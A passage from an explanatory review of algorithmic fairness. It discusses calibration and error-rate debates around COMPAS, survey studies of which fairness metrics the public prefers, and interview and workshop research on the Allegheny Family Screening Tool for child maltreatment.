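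Critics also question whether fairness requires calibration. The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares risk scores with hiring, where people don't normally see a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and asks why algorithms should be different. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that the answer depends on who uses the score and for what. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which for their purposes means treatment that leaves a socially significant group worse off.

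In their first case, Ann and Bob choose films using scores that estimate how likely they are to enjoy each one. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob wastes more evenings and men as a group lose out. Equal error rates wouldn't protect him. If Bob's bad recommendations are films he had a 10% chance of liking and Ann's are films she had a 40% chance of liking, they may get the same number of bad recommendations, but Bob is still worse off.

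In the second case, a judge deciding on parole sees only "high risk" or "low risk". The labels have equal error rates for men and women but are not calibrated between them. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. On that assumption, the miscalibration does not discriminate against either group, because men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to be harmed.

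Loi and Heitz's conclusion depends heavily on how they count the harm. In the worked example, both groups have a false positive rate of 20%, and the court wrongly flags 100 people in Group A and 150 in Group B. People who would not reoffend face the same risk in either group, but averaged over everyone the court scores, the harm is 50% higher in Group B. Loi and Heitz concede in a footnote that their conclusion changes under this second way of counting. They also describe a competing view, on which equal predictive accuracy matters to what a judge should believe about a defendant, and error rates matter to what the judge should do. Long's argument is convincing as an answer to the individual student. It is less convincing as an answer to a community that asks why so many of its harmless members are in jail, because the community is asking how a burden falls on a group, which was not the student's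 complaint.

### What the mathematics leaves undecided

Neither the identity nor the theorem determines how bad one error is compared with the other. If correct decisions cost nothing, Long's expected-value formula sets the threshold for detention at the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a false negative. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as costly as a false positive. The threshold is a 28% risk at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. Both are well below the average risk of any rearrest in either racial group in Broward. People who consider needless detention a violation of rights may reject this kind of calculation altogether.

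The choice of which outcome to predict is also open. COMPAS's critics and defenders both tested it against arrests, which reflect what police did as well as what defendants did. Suppose half the people in each group of the worked example commit a new crime, and police arrest all of those in Group A but only half of those in Group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 25%, as before, but a score perfectly calibrated to arrests understates the risk of crime in Group B by half. This is label bias, the same problem as in the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness.

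ProPublica observed in its answer to Northpointe that the company's customers are mainly judges, and that a judge has good reason to ask whether a flag is informative and equally reliable for both races. A defendant who is not later arrested has reason to ask how likely the tool was to flag someone like her. Both questions have correct numerical answers, but a court that uses the score still has to decide how much weight to give the judge's question and the defendant's.

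## Surveys on crime and cancer prediction: which metrics the public prefers

A court or hospital choosing between conflicting metrics could ask the public which one it prefers. Researchers have done this since 2018, mostly by asking paid online respondents in the United States about predictions of crime or cancer. The results conflict. In one experiment, most people's choices matched demographic parity, while in another, people tended to favour equal false positive rates. In a more recent experiment, many participants stopped favouring equality once they saw that a model worked better for one group than for the other.

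### Inferring a metric from people's choices

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, studied which fairness metrics people prefer without asking about the metrics directly. They recruited 100 people for a crime scenario and 100 for a skin-cancer scenario through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants saw the race, gender and actual outcome of ten imaginary defendants or patients, along with two algorithms' predictions for each. They picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory, explained why, and repeated this up to 20 times with different pairs. The two algorithms in a pair were always equally accurate overall.

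A computer program then calculated which of four metrics best fitted each person's choices. The four were demographic parity, equal false negative rates, error parity (the same share of wrong predictions in each group) and equal false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, so equalizing it amounts to predictive parity.

To see how the inference works, suppose four of five men and one of five women reoffend, and each algorithm makes two mistakes.

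| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 men, 0 women | 4 men, 3 women |
| Wrong predictions | 1 man, 1 woman | 0 men, 2 women |
| Reoffenders missed | 0 of 4 men, 1 of 1 woman | 0 of 4 men, 0 of 1 woman |

Someone who cares about error parity should pick Algorithm 2 as more discriminatory, because all its mistakes are about women. Someone who cares about demographic parity should pick Algorithm 1, because it flags every man and no woman. Someone who cares about equal false negative rates should also pick Algorithm 1, because it misses the only woman who reoffends. Picking Algorithm 1 therefore doesn't show which of these last two metrics a person prefers, so the program would next present a pair on which the two metrics disagree.

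The program also allows for mistakes. It assumes that a person who follows metric $h$ picks Algorithm 1 with probability

$$P(\text{Algorithm 1} \mid h) = \frac{e^{I_h(1)}}{e^{I_h(1)} + e^{I_h(2)}}$$

where $I_h$ measures how unequal the groups are on the quantity that $h$ compares. In the example, a follower of demographic parity would pick Algorithm 1 about 62% of the time and a follower of error parity about 38%. Picking it therefore raises the odds of demographic parity over error parity by a factor of 1.6. In simulations, about 20 well-chosen pairs identified a person's metric, whereas random pairs took at least 600.

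Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched when the probability of one metric passed 80%.

| Matched metric | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had registered different predictions in advance, expecting people to prefer equal false negative or false positive rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. The result varied little with gender, age, education or politics, although 74% of the sample was liberal.

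Demographic parity had an advantage in this task because people can see who gets flagged without checking what happened afterwards. One participant whom the program matched with demographic parity wrote, "It expected only black females to reoffend." To reduce the effort of comparing metrics, Srivastava and colleagues ran a smaller test that showed participants the disparities already calculated. In the crime scenario, 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity, so effort probably doesn't explain that result. Only 9 of 20 matched it in the cancer scenario.

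A more serious problem is that the main experiment left out equal false positive rates, the metric at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. The researchers added it in a follow-up with 50 people per scenario but removed demographic parity, so they never tested the two metrics against each other. In the follow-up's crime scenario, 32% of participants gave answers that matched equal false positive rates, more than any other metric, and half matched none of the metrics.

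A separate questionnaire tested whether people care more about accuracy when the stakes are high. It offered three algorithms:

| Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave accuracy more weight for skin cancer than for flu symptoms, and more for prison sentences than for bail. But the equal algorithm is worse for both women and men than the most accurate one, so participants' rejection of it doesn't show what they would choose if helping one group meant harming the other, which is the difficult case in criminal justice.

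*Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2023) proposes inferring people's views on fairness from even simpler answers, by asking only whether they agree with a decision. Its example is matching donated kidneys to patients, where patients and donors' families can't assess an organ medically but may still have views on who gets it. An auditor can calculate exactly how often people reject a given score in each group. The auditor can only estimate equal opportunity within bounds, because someone who rejects a score of 8 out of 10 hasn't said which score would be right. Both calculations use people's opinions in place of the true outcome.

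### Comparing imperfect bail models

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) showed people the trade-off explicitly. They told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model to decide on bail for people facing non-violent charges. Each participant compared two models using bar charts that showed how each one treated White and African-American defendants.

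In one comparison, the first model mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each group, but its predictions were correct 79% of the time for one race and 53% for the other. The second was correct 61% of the time for both races, but mistakenly denied bail to 45% of one and 24% of the other. Harrison and colleagues took some of these figures from the COMPAS data and made up the rest. They tested every pair of four properties: equal accuracy, equal false positive rates, equal chances of bail (demographic parity) and not using race as an input. They also varied which race did worse, which made twelve versions with about 40 people each.

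Only three versions produced a statistically significant preference, each time for equal false positive rates.

| Alternative to equal false positive rates | Race at a disadvantage | Preferred equal false positive rates | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | White | 53.7% | 14.6% |
| Equal accuracy | Black | 56.8% | 18.2% |
| Equal chances of bail | White | 47.4% | 15.8% |

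The remaining participants were unsure. In the other nine versions, at least 24.4% of participants preferred each side. In one of those nine, participants chose between equal false positive rates and equal chances of bail, with Black defendants at a disadvantage. The conflict with Srivastava and colleagues' result therefore comes from a single version of the survey, in which White defendants did worse. The groups were too small to show whether participants' preferences depended on which race was at a disadvantage.

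People also distinguished between bias and unfairness. 39% of participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but not being very fair. One explained that a model with equal false positive rates was unbiased but still had a high error rate, because it mistakenly denied bail to 35% of people. Group metrics don't capture this complaint because they compare groups without measuring how often the model is wrong overall.

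Only one model got a significantly positive fairness rating. It did not use race and granted bail to more Black than White defendants, and 80.6% of participants rated it mostly or completely fair. When the same model favoured White defendants, 51.2% gave it those ratings.

In eight of the twelve versions, a significant majority of participants (58.3% to 80.5%) preferred a human judge to either model. Of the reasons they gave, 76.7% referred to a judge's ability to consider each case individually. Participants had seen error rates for the models but not for judges. Still, asking only which model was better would not have shown how many people objected to both.

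### Which facts about a defendant are fair to use

People can also object to a risk score because of the questions it is based on, whatever its error rates. COMPAS uses a long questionnaire that asks defendants, for example, how many of their friends have been arrested and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 people whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information from this questionnaire in bail decisions. Of the respondents, 196 were Mechanical Turk workers and 380 came from a survey company's panel that roughly matched the US census. The table shows the share of Mechanical Turk workers who chose 5 or more on a seven-point fairness scale.

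| Information about the defendant | Rated fair to use |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

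More than half the workers rated five of the ten inputs as unfair, although none of them is a protected attribute. A model that excludes race and gender can therefore satisfy unawareness and still use inputs that most of the workers considered unfair.

To find out why, the researchers asked participants to rate each input on eight properties. Participants judged whether the input is relevant, reliable to assess, private, and something the defendant can change. They also judged whether it makes someone more likely to break bail and whether using it creates a vicious cycle. The last two properties concerned discrimination, namely whether using the input hurts protected groups and whether membership of such a group causes the input.

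Relevance mattered most. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing the outcome and 1.27 for reliability. The two discrimination properties had no significant effect, but respondents weren't asked about using race or gender, so this doesn't show that people are indifferent to discrimination.

Participants disagreed most about causes, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes someone more likely to break bail. Yet one simple statistical model could use a person's eight ratings to predict whether they would call an input fair, with 88% accuracy for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties similarly and disagree mainly about the facts. If so, better evidence about what causes reoffending could settle some disputes over fairness.

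This conclusion is uncertain. Someone may call the question about friends' arrests irrelevant because they dislike it, and evidence would then do little to change their view. The researchers found that people rated the properties much the same way when the survey never mentioned fairness. That rules out a large effect of the survey's wording, but people could have had a view on fairness before they took the survey.

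### Infra-marginality and the reasons for a gap

Participants in the crime and cancer experiments saw how predictions or errors differed between groups, but not why. The reason matters because a decision-maker can apply the same standard to everyone and still produce unequal error rates, as in Brian Hedden's coin example.

Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. The marginal cases are the people at the cut-off, and they show whether a decision-maker holds both groups to the same standard. An error rate also averages over people further from the cut-off, so it depends partly on how risk is distributed within each group.

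Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested how such information affects people's judgements. They described an AI system that detects cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there were three times as much training data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

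- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

The 28 questions combined seven versions of the separate models' accuracy with four versions of the data balance. Tong and colleagues used accuracy instead of cancer rates because the rates are easy to misread. Where cancer is rare, a model that predicts everyone is healthy is almost always right.

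When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated final systems higher if they treated the races equally. When participants had no information about the separate models, they preferred equal accuracy at the higher level. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. It clearly beat the compromise, which was equal accuracy at the average level. The evidence that it beat equal accuracy at the higher level was weaker, with p-values below 0.1 in three of four comparisons, when the usual threshold is 0.05.

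That last preference is odd, because 88% accuracy for both races helps Race B without making Race A worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models' accuracy as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for Race B when a model built for that group reached only 78%. We can't tell from the ratings whether participants were judging what is fair or what is possible.

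Participants could infer a possible cause of the gap from the amount of training data for each race. If Race A has more data and the better model, the gap may come from the data, and the hospital could try to fix it by collecting more from Race B. In those cases, the three systems' ratings did not differ significantly. If Race A has more data but the worse model, a shortage of data can't explain the gap, and cancer may be harder to detect in that group. In those cases, the system that kept the gap scored significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a gap more readily when it seems to come from the difficulty of the task. The results fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it, because the same system had the highest average rating in both situations, and a significant result in only one doesn't prove that the two differ.

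The sample was also unusual. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited participants through the university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, its graduate dormitories, and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who started, 85 finished and passed the attention and consistency checks. Their average age was about 30, and 52 of them rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7. Respondents like these know that training data affects accuracy, but other patients may not make that connection.

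The scenario also leaves out the history behind real gaps between groups. In the hospital software that used cost as a proxy for illness, the data differed by race partly because Black patients had received less care. A participant who knows only that a model works less well for "Race B" can't tell whether the cause is biology, poor records or past neglect.

### Choosing a metric in four countries

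Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. They explained the metrics and asked people to choose among them for hiring, an employee award and a student art prize. They gave the metrics plain names, such as "equal ratio" for demographic parity and "equal probability for qualified candidates" for equal opportunity. They added quantitative parity, a metric that earlier researchers had largely ignored, which requires equal numbers from each group. If 100 men and 20 women apply for 12 jobs, quantitative parity means hiring six of each, whereas demographic parity means hiring ten men and two women.

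The analysis included only the 1,533 people who correctly answered at least half of the questions that tested their understanding.

| Country | People included | Most popular metric overall |
|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalized odds |
| France | 241 | Quantitative parity |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity |

Country made more difference to people's choice of metric than gender or religion. Sasaki and colleagues had expected France to resemble the United States and China to resemble Japan, but Japan and the United States were more alike. They suggest that French respondents chose quantitative parity (equal numbers) because affirmative action is common in France. However, when the French respondents rated each metric separately, they found all four about equally suitable. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have picked quantitative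 parity because it was the easiest to understand and the first on the list. The French result also comes from only a quarter of the people surveyed there.

Between 30% and 40% of people in each country chose the same metric in all three scenarios. If everyone had chosen at random among four metrics, about 6% would have done so. Most people changed their answer at least once, even though two of the scenarios concerned men and women at work.

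### Why the surveys disagree

Studies in this field often have conflicting results. Starke, Baleis and colleagues reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), and the version published in 2022 covers 58. The 39 studies disagree on whether people consider algorithms fairer than human decision-makers. Seven of them measured fairness with a single question, and none used a validated scale designed for algorithms. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) is a more recent attempt to standardize the measurement.

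A survey's format can lead participants to favour a particular metric. Srivastava and colleagues showed individual predictions, so participants had to work out any error rates themselves. Harrison and colleagues displayed the rates and described a false positive as a person "mistakenly denied bail", which makes the harm obvious. They think this difference in presentation may explain why the two studies' results differ. According to Lindermayr and colleagues, people with little time or motivation judge fairness from simple cues instead of examining the whole system, which is a psychological reason to expect such effects.

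The studies also differed in what they asked. Srivastava and colleagues asked only about discrimination, while Harrison and colleagues also asked which model people would want to see in use. A participant may find one algorithm more discriminatory and still want a court to use it, perhaps because it makes fewer harmful mistakes.

People's judgements of fairness also depend on the options they are given. Starke and colleagues reviewed two studies in which participants compared three ways to divide loan money between applicants: equally, all to the person most likely to repay, or in proportion to each person's repayment rate. Participants considered the proportional split the fairest. A judge can't split a release decision, so this result doesn't apply to bail.

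Information about consequences can change people's minds. In another study in the review, respondents generally opposed using race and gender to assess defendants before trial, but support rose substantially after the researchers explained that using these attributes could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. It is unclear which answer should count as the public's view, since people gave the first without help and the second depends on which facts the researchers chose to present.

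Starke and colleagues cite two studies in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it gave them a good result. Participants in the crime and cancer surveys had no personal stake in their answers. This may make them more impartial, but they also never had to live with the metric they chose.

Finally, the respondents are rarely people a system affects. Of the 39 studies, 23 took place in the United States, and most of the surveys about bail and cancer relied on online workers or students. *Where Is the Normative Proof? (2020)* questions whether people's judgements can serve as a standard for testing metrics at all. Even if they can, Mechanical Turk workers may not judge a bail model as defendants would. Harrison and colleagues had too few non-White participants to test whether a participant's race affected the answers, and they suggest repeating the survey with people who have been through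 the criminal justice system.

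## Child maltreatment screening: interviews with parents and social workers

In child protection, researchers have gone beyond online respondents and interviewed parents, social workers and hotline staff, many of them about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). The tool scores reports of suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

### What the tool predicts and who sees the score

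When a teacher or relative calls Allegheny County's hotline, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which usually means sending a caseworker to investigate, or to screen it out. The county's Department of Human Services says it must investigate the most serious allegations, those of physical and sexual abuse (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). State law lets the county decide whether to investigate reports of a less specific risk of harm, and the tool is used for these reports.

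Call screeners and their supervisors have used the AFST since August 2016. They can look up hundreds of details about the people named in a report, including earlier child welfare cases, criminal records and use of public assistance, but can't review them all for every call. The tool condenses these records into one score. Staff are supposed to weigh the score alongside what the caller said, although *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores.

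The score estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* instead describes it as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years." These outcomes differ because some harm never comes to anyone's attention, and a removal depends on what investigators find and how a court views the family. Removal is a proxy for harm, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the hospital software. Removal also depends partly on the decision the tool informs, since a family that nobody investigates is less likely to lose a child.

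The tool predicts removal moderately well. A 2019 internal county report found that the tool ranked a child who was later removed above one who wasn't about 72% of the time.

The county introduced a second version in December 2018. In January 2023, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that federal officials were looking into concerns about discrimination against families with disabilities (*Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, 2023). In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use. Other places have similar tools. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 count of 11 states using algorithms in their child welfare systems.

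### What workers do with the score

Because staff can disagree with the score, its error rates don't determine which families the county investigates. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared workers' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool labels high risk. The table covers only reports that staff were free to screen out.

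| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rule: every high-risk label | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the disparity the tool would have produced on its own. The first two rows support this, but the county has never let the tool decide alone. The racial gap was almost the same as in workers' decisions before August 2016. Other things may have changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the last two rows what effect the tool had.

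These results come from a second analysis, which the researchers ran after the county sent them corrected records, and some of the findings changed. In the first analysis, the share of children screened in appeared to rise by about ten percentage points after the tool arrived, and the hypothetical rule was more accurate than workers (51.0% against 46.5%). With the corrected records, the rise disappeared and workers were slightly more accurate than the rule (50.4% against 48.4%). The racial comparison in the first two rows held after the correction.

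Accuracy here means agreement with the outcome the tool predicts. Call screeners don't necessarily try to predict a removal two years away, so low accuracy doesn't mean they made bad decisions about a child's safety. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarizes a study in which call screeners had received little information about how the tool worked, found its behaviour unpredictable, and made a game of working it out together.

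*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. They didn't object to algorithms on principle. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another county, tested a tool by the same developers that also predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Teams saw the score in a meeting and discussed each report until they agreed on a response. Before the trial, the workers were trained, with examples, not to decide by the tool alone, so they too could disagree with a score.

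### The county's case and the critics' case

The county's argument starts with child safety. Dalton, who directs the department, told WITF (2021), a Pennsylvania public broadcaster, about the tool's role at the critical moment when a screener decides whether to investigate a case or set it aside. According to WITF, screeners in the county had often made the wrong choice, even when they had background information about the family. Supporters of such tools argue that ignoring available records would itself be unethical if using them could protect children.

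The tool has also had an unusual amount of outside review. The county published an ethical analysis by two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who judged the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. It also commissioned Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince to assess the tool's effects on accuracy and workload. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) counted a decision to screen in as accurate if investigators then took further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures are practical, but they depend on how caseworkers and callers behave as well as on what happens to the child.

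Critics object to the data and to the child welfare system that uses it. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks argues that such tools oversample the poor, because a family that relies on public services leaves more records for the model to search than a family that pays for private help. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the AFST's design, notes that many scholars now call child welfare the "family regulation system" because they believe it often responds to poverty with punishment instead of support.

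Much of the dispute arises because the two sides compare the tool with different things. The county compares it with call screeners who have the same records but no score, while many critics compare it with a system that would investigate fewer poor families. Making the score more accurate does little to address these critics' objection.

### Asking which metric is fair

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, assumed that a tool like the AFST would be used and asked what would make it fair. They built an interface for people without technical training and used it in video interviews of about 90 minutes with twelve people. Eight were social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, and four were parents. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with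 the county's child welfare system. They used artificial cases modelled on the county's data and reduced the score to a label of high or low risk.

The interface had three views. The group view drew a bar chart of the algorithm's performance for whichever groups the participant wanted to compare, such as infants and adolescents. The case-by-case view put two children's cases side by side on cards. The similarity view placed one case at the left of a plot and arranged all the others by their distance from it, coloured by the algorithm's prediction. For two cases $p$ and $q$, the distance was

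$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(q_i-p_i)^2}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the cases' values for feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that the participant gave that feature. If a participant set the weight for the wealth of the region to zero, two cases that differed only in wealth would land on the same spot, and different colours there would mean that the algorithm treated them differently for a reason the participant rejected. This view therefore let participants define similarity for themselves.

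Participants thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers heard their reasons as well as their answers. They first compared pairs of cases without seeing predictions, beginning with pairs that differed in one feature. The researchers also asked about three group criteria at this stage. Participants then looked at random pairs with the predictions shown, searched the similarity plot for similar cases with different predictions, and explored the group view.

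The three criteria were unawareness (the algorithm ignores an attribute), demographic parity (it labels equal shares of each group as high risk) and equalized odds (its false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups). Participants said whether a fair algorithm should meet each criterion for each of five attributes. The table shows how many of the twelve said yes.

| Attribute | Unawareness | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
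|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Child's gender | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Family's race | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Use of public assistance | 5 | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| Alleged perpetrator's gender | 6 | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| Share of all answers | 41.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

The 5 and the two ranges follow from the overall percentages. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as a slight preference for equalized odds, and they found no clear difference between parents and social workers. If two of the twelve participants had switched away from equalized odds, only half would have supported it.

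Participants' views on unawareness depended on whether they considered an attribute a real sign of risk. Most wanted the algorithm to use a child's age, because a child too young to talk can't tell anyone about abuse. They split evenly on race. One parent thought including it would allow systemic racism. This parent would use race "only to report certain disparities", which would mean checking the predictions for disparities without using race to make them. A social work student wanted the algorithm to use a family's race to counteract bias.

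Many participants liked demographic parity as a goal but didn't think an algorithm had to meet it to be fair. They expected real differences in risk, especially between age groups. One social work student pointed out that the records could mislead in either direction. The student explained that children under five have fewer adults watching them outside the home, so older children may have more referrals without suffering more abuse. Participants were evenly split on race, which surprised the researchers because the large share of Black children in investigations and foster care is one of the most common indicators of bias in child welfare.

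Equalized odds appealed to people who wanted predictions to be accurate for everyone. Several became less enthusiastic when they considered how to achieve it. If the algorithm works better for one group, designers may have to make it worse for that group to equalize the rates. Participants generally opposed this, including some who had endorsed equalized odds. Others wanted higher accuracy for larger groups or for the children most at risk. One student rejected equalized odds partly because she wanted to see where the algorithm was less accurate and find out why.

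The numbers are harder to interpret than the reasons participants gave. Participants judged the criteria one at a time and could say yes to all three, although demographic parity and equalized odds usually conflict when base rates differ. They also understood the questions differently, which a survey that recorded only yes or no would not have shown. Some took "Should a fair algorithm do this?" to mean that meeting the criterion would be enough to make the algorithm fair. Others took it to mean that an algorithm that failed the criterion would be unfair, or that someone should force the algorithm to meet it. One parent said no to demographic parity for every attribute because a fair algorithm doesn't have to meet it. A student with a similar view said unequal numbers were acceptable as long as detection was fair.

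The result also differs from that of Srivastava and colleagues, whose online respondents mostly made choices consistent with demographic parity. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in context and participants may explain this. The method may matter as much, since Srivastava and colleagues inferred a metric from people's choices, while Cheng and colleagues explained the metrics and asked people about them.

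### Comparing individual children

For 14 fixed pairs of cases, participants said whether the algorithm should give both children the same label or treat only one as high risk. All twelve agreed on one pair, prioritizing the child with the more serious allegation. On five pairs, at least ten gave the same answer. In three of those five, the cases differed only in the child's gender, the family's race or the perpetrator's gender, and most participants wanted both children to get the same label.

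When two cases differed only in the child's age, six participants prioritized the younger child and five wanted the same label for both. Answers varied most for a pair of cases that differed in the child's age, gender and number of parents. Four participants wanted equal treatment, five chose the younger boy with two parents, and three chose the older girl with a single parent.

Cheng and colleagues emphasize the lack of consensus, but a majority agreed on 11 of the 14 pairs. An agency that wanted a rough list of important features could learn a lot from these answers. But a programmer who turned each answer into a rule, so that case A must score higher than case B, would have to overrule at least one participant on 13 of the 14 pairs. Cheng and colleagues mention voting and group discussion as ways to settle such conflicts. They did not retrain a model on the answers, so they did not test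 whether participants' views would improve the tool. Later researchers built similar interfaces for loan decisions.

Participants also struggled to compare cases when several features differed, even though these cases were simpler than real ones, which involve over a hundred attributes. Some invented a story to fill in missing facts, and others counted the points for and against each child. Some called a prediction unfair because it looked wrong for one child, without comparing that child with anyone else.

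For one pair, eleven of the twelve participants prioritized the child with more previous referrals, even though the families also differed in race. That choice seems reasonable if previous referrals measure danger to the child, an assumption that people with direct experience of child protection have questioned.

### Asking whether to predict at all

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. The researchers found that distrust of the existing system contributed greatly to people's discomfort with algorithms, and proposed more transparency and better communication.

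*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (slides, Chouldechova 2020) gives an example of how much communication mattered. Participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, and as a bigger threat if the chance was four in five. They entirely opposed mentioning a statistical tool in this situation. An agency could respond by wording the offer differently, or conclude that these families don't want it to score them. The workshops' scenarios concerned specific design choices, which made the first response easier to reach. Two of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had also helped develop the Allegheny tool.

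For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom an agency had investigated, people who worked in child welfare, or both. After a ten-minute explanation of predictive models, participants spent an hour discussing what an ideal system for protecting children would look like and what was good and bad about the models. They then had 20 minutes to propose changes to the models or to child welfare itself.

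Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one trusted child protective services to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not. Their answers changed little between the start and end of the workshop, so the discussion probably didn't cause their opposition.

The main objection was to what happens to a family after a high score. One parent described investigators who stripped her child and searched her cabinets. Another had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants chose which child to "prioritize", and one wanted an algorithm to prioritize people of colour because they needed the help. But many parents in these workshops expected an investigation to bring surveillance instead of help, so they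 thought prioritizing Black families would increase the harm.

This disagreement affects how to interpret a metric such as equalized odds, which doesn't measure whether a correct high-risk label benefits the family. Families may want the algorithm to find them if the response is a visit from someone who offers childcare or rent money. But if the response may lead to losing a child, an algorithm that satisfies equalized odds can still expose families in every group to an intervention they don't want.

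Participants also disputed what the data measure. One former foster child who now runs a private agency argued that six earlier cases meant six times when the authorities had failed to help: "It's measuring the system." On this view, the history that eleven of Cheng and colleagues' twelve participants used as a reason for concern reflects more on the agency than on the parents. Several people wanted the models to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and the people who report families instead, using the same records. Two suggested a tool that would advise teachers and other legally mandated reporters when not to report a family, or where else to send it for help.

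Other proposals needed little or no technology: smaller caseloads, better training, changes to reporting laws, and direct payments to families. In case agencies kept the models, many participants also suggested safeguards such as regular checks for racial bias and a ban on using postcodes and demographic data. A ban on demographic data resembles unawareness and may conflict with the checks, because researchers have suggested using such data to reduce disparities in the predictions.

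Participants didn't always judge the predictive models and the child welfare system alike. One parent wanted to reform child welfare but abolish the models. Two people who worked in child welfare wanted to abolish the system but keep the models. A licensing official thought that large reforms would take years and that models with better data could reduce individual workers' bias in the meantime, which is close to the county's argument.

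Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models at all. Their participants' experience makes the objections hard to dismiss, but the sample can't show how common those objections are. Many participants joined through the researchers' contacts or an organization for affected parents, most lived in New York or California, and few had been in foster care as children. Comparing this study with the one by Cheng and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the question asked, because the two studies also recruited different people. The comparison does show how much a question can leave out, since someone asked whether error rates should be equal can't answer by proposing to spend the money on housing.

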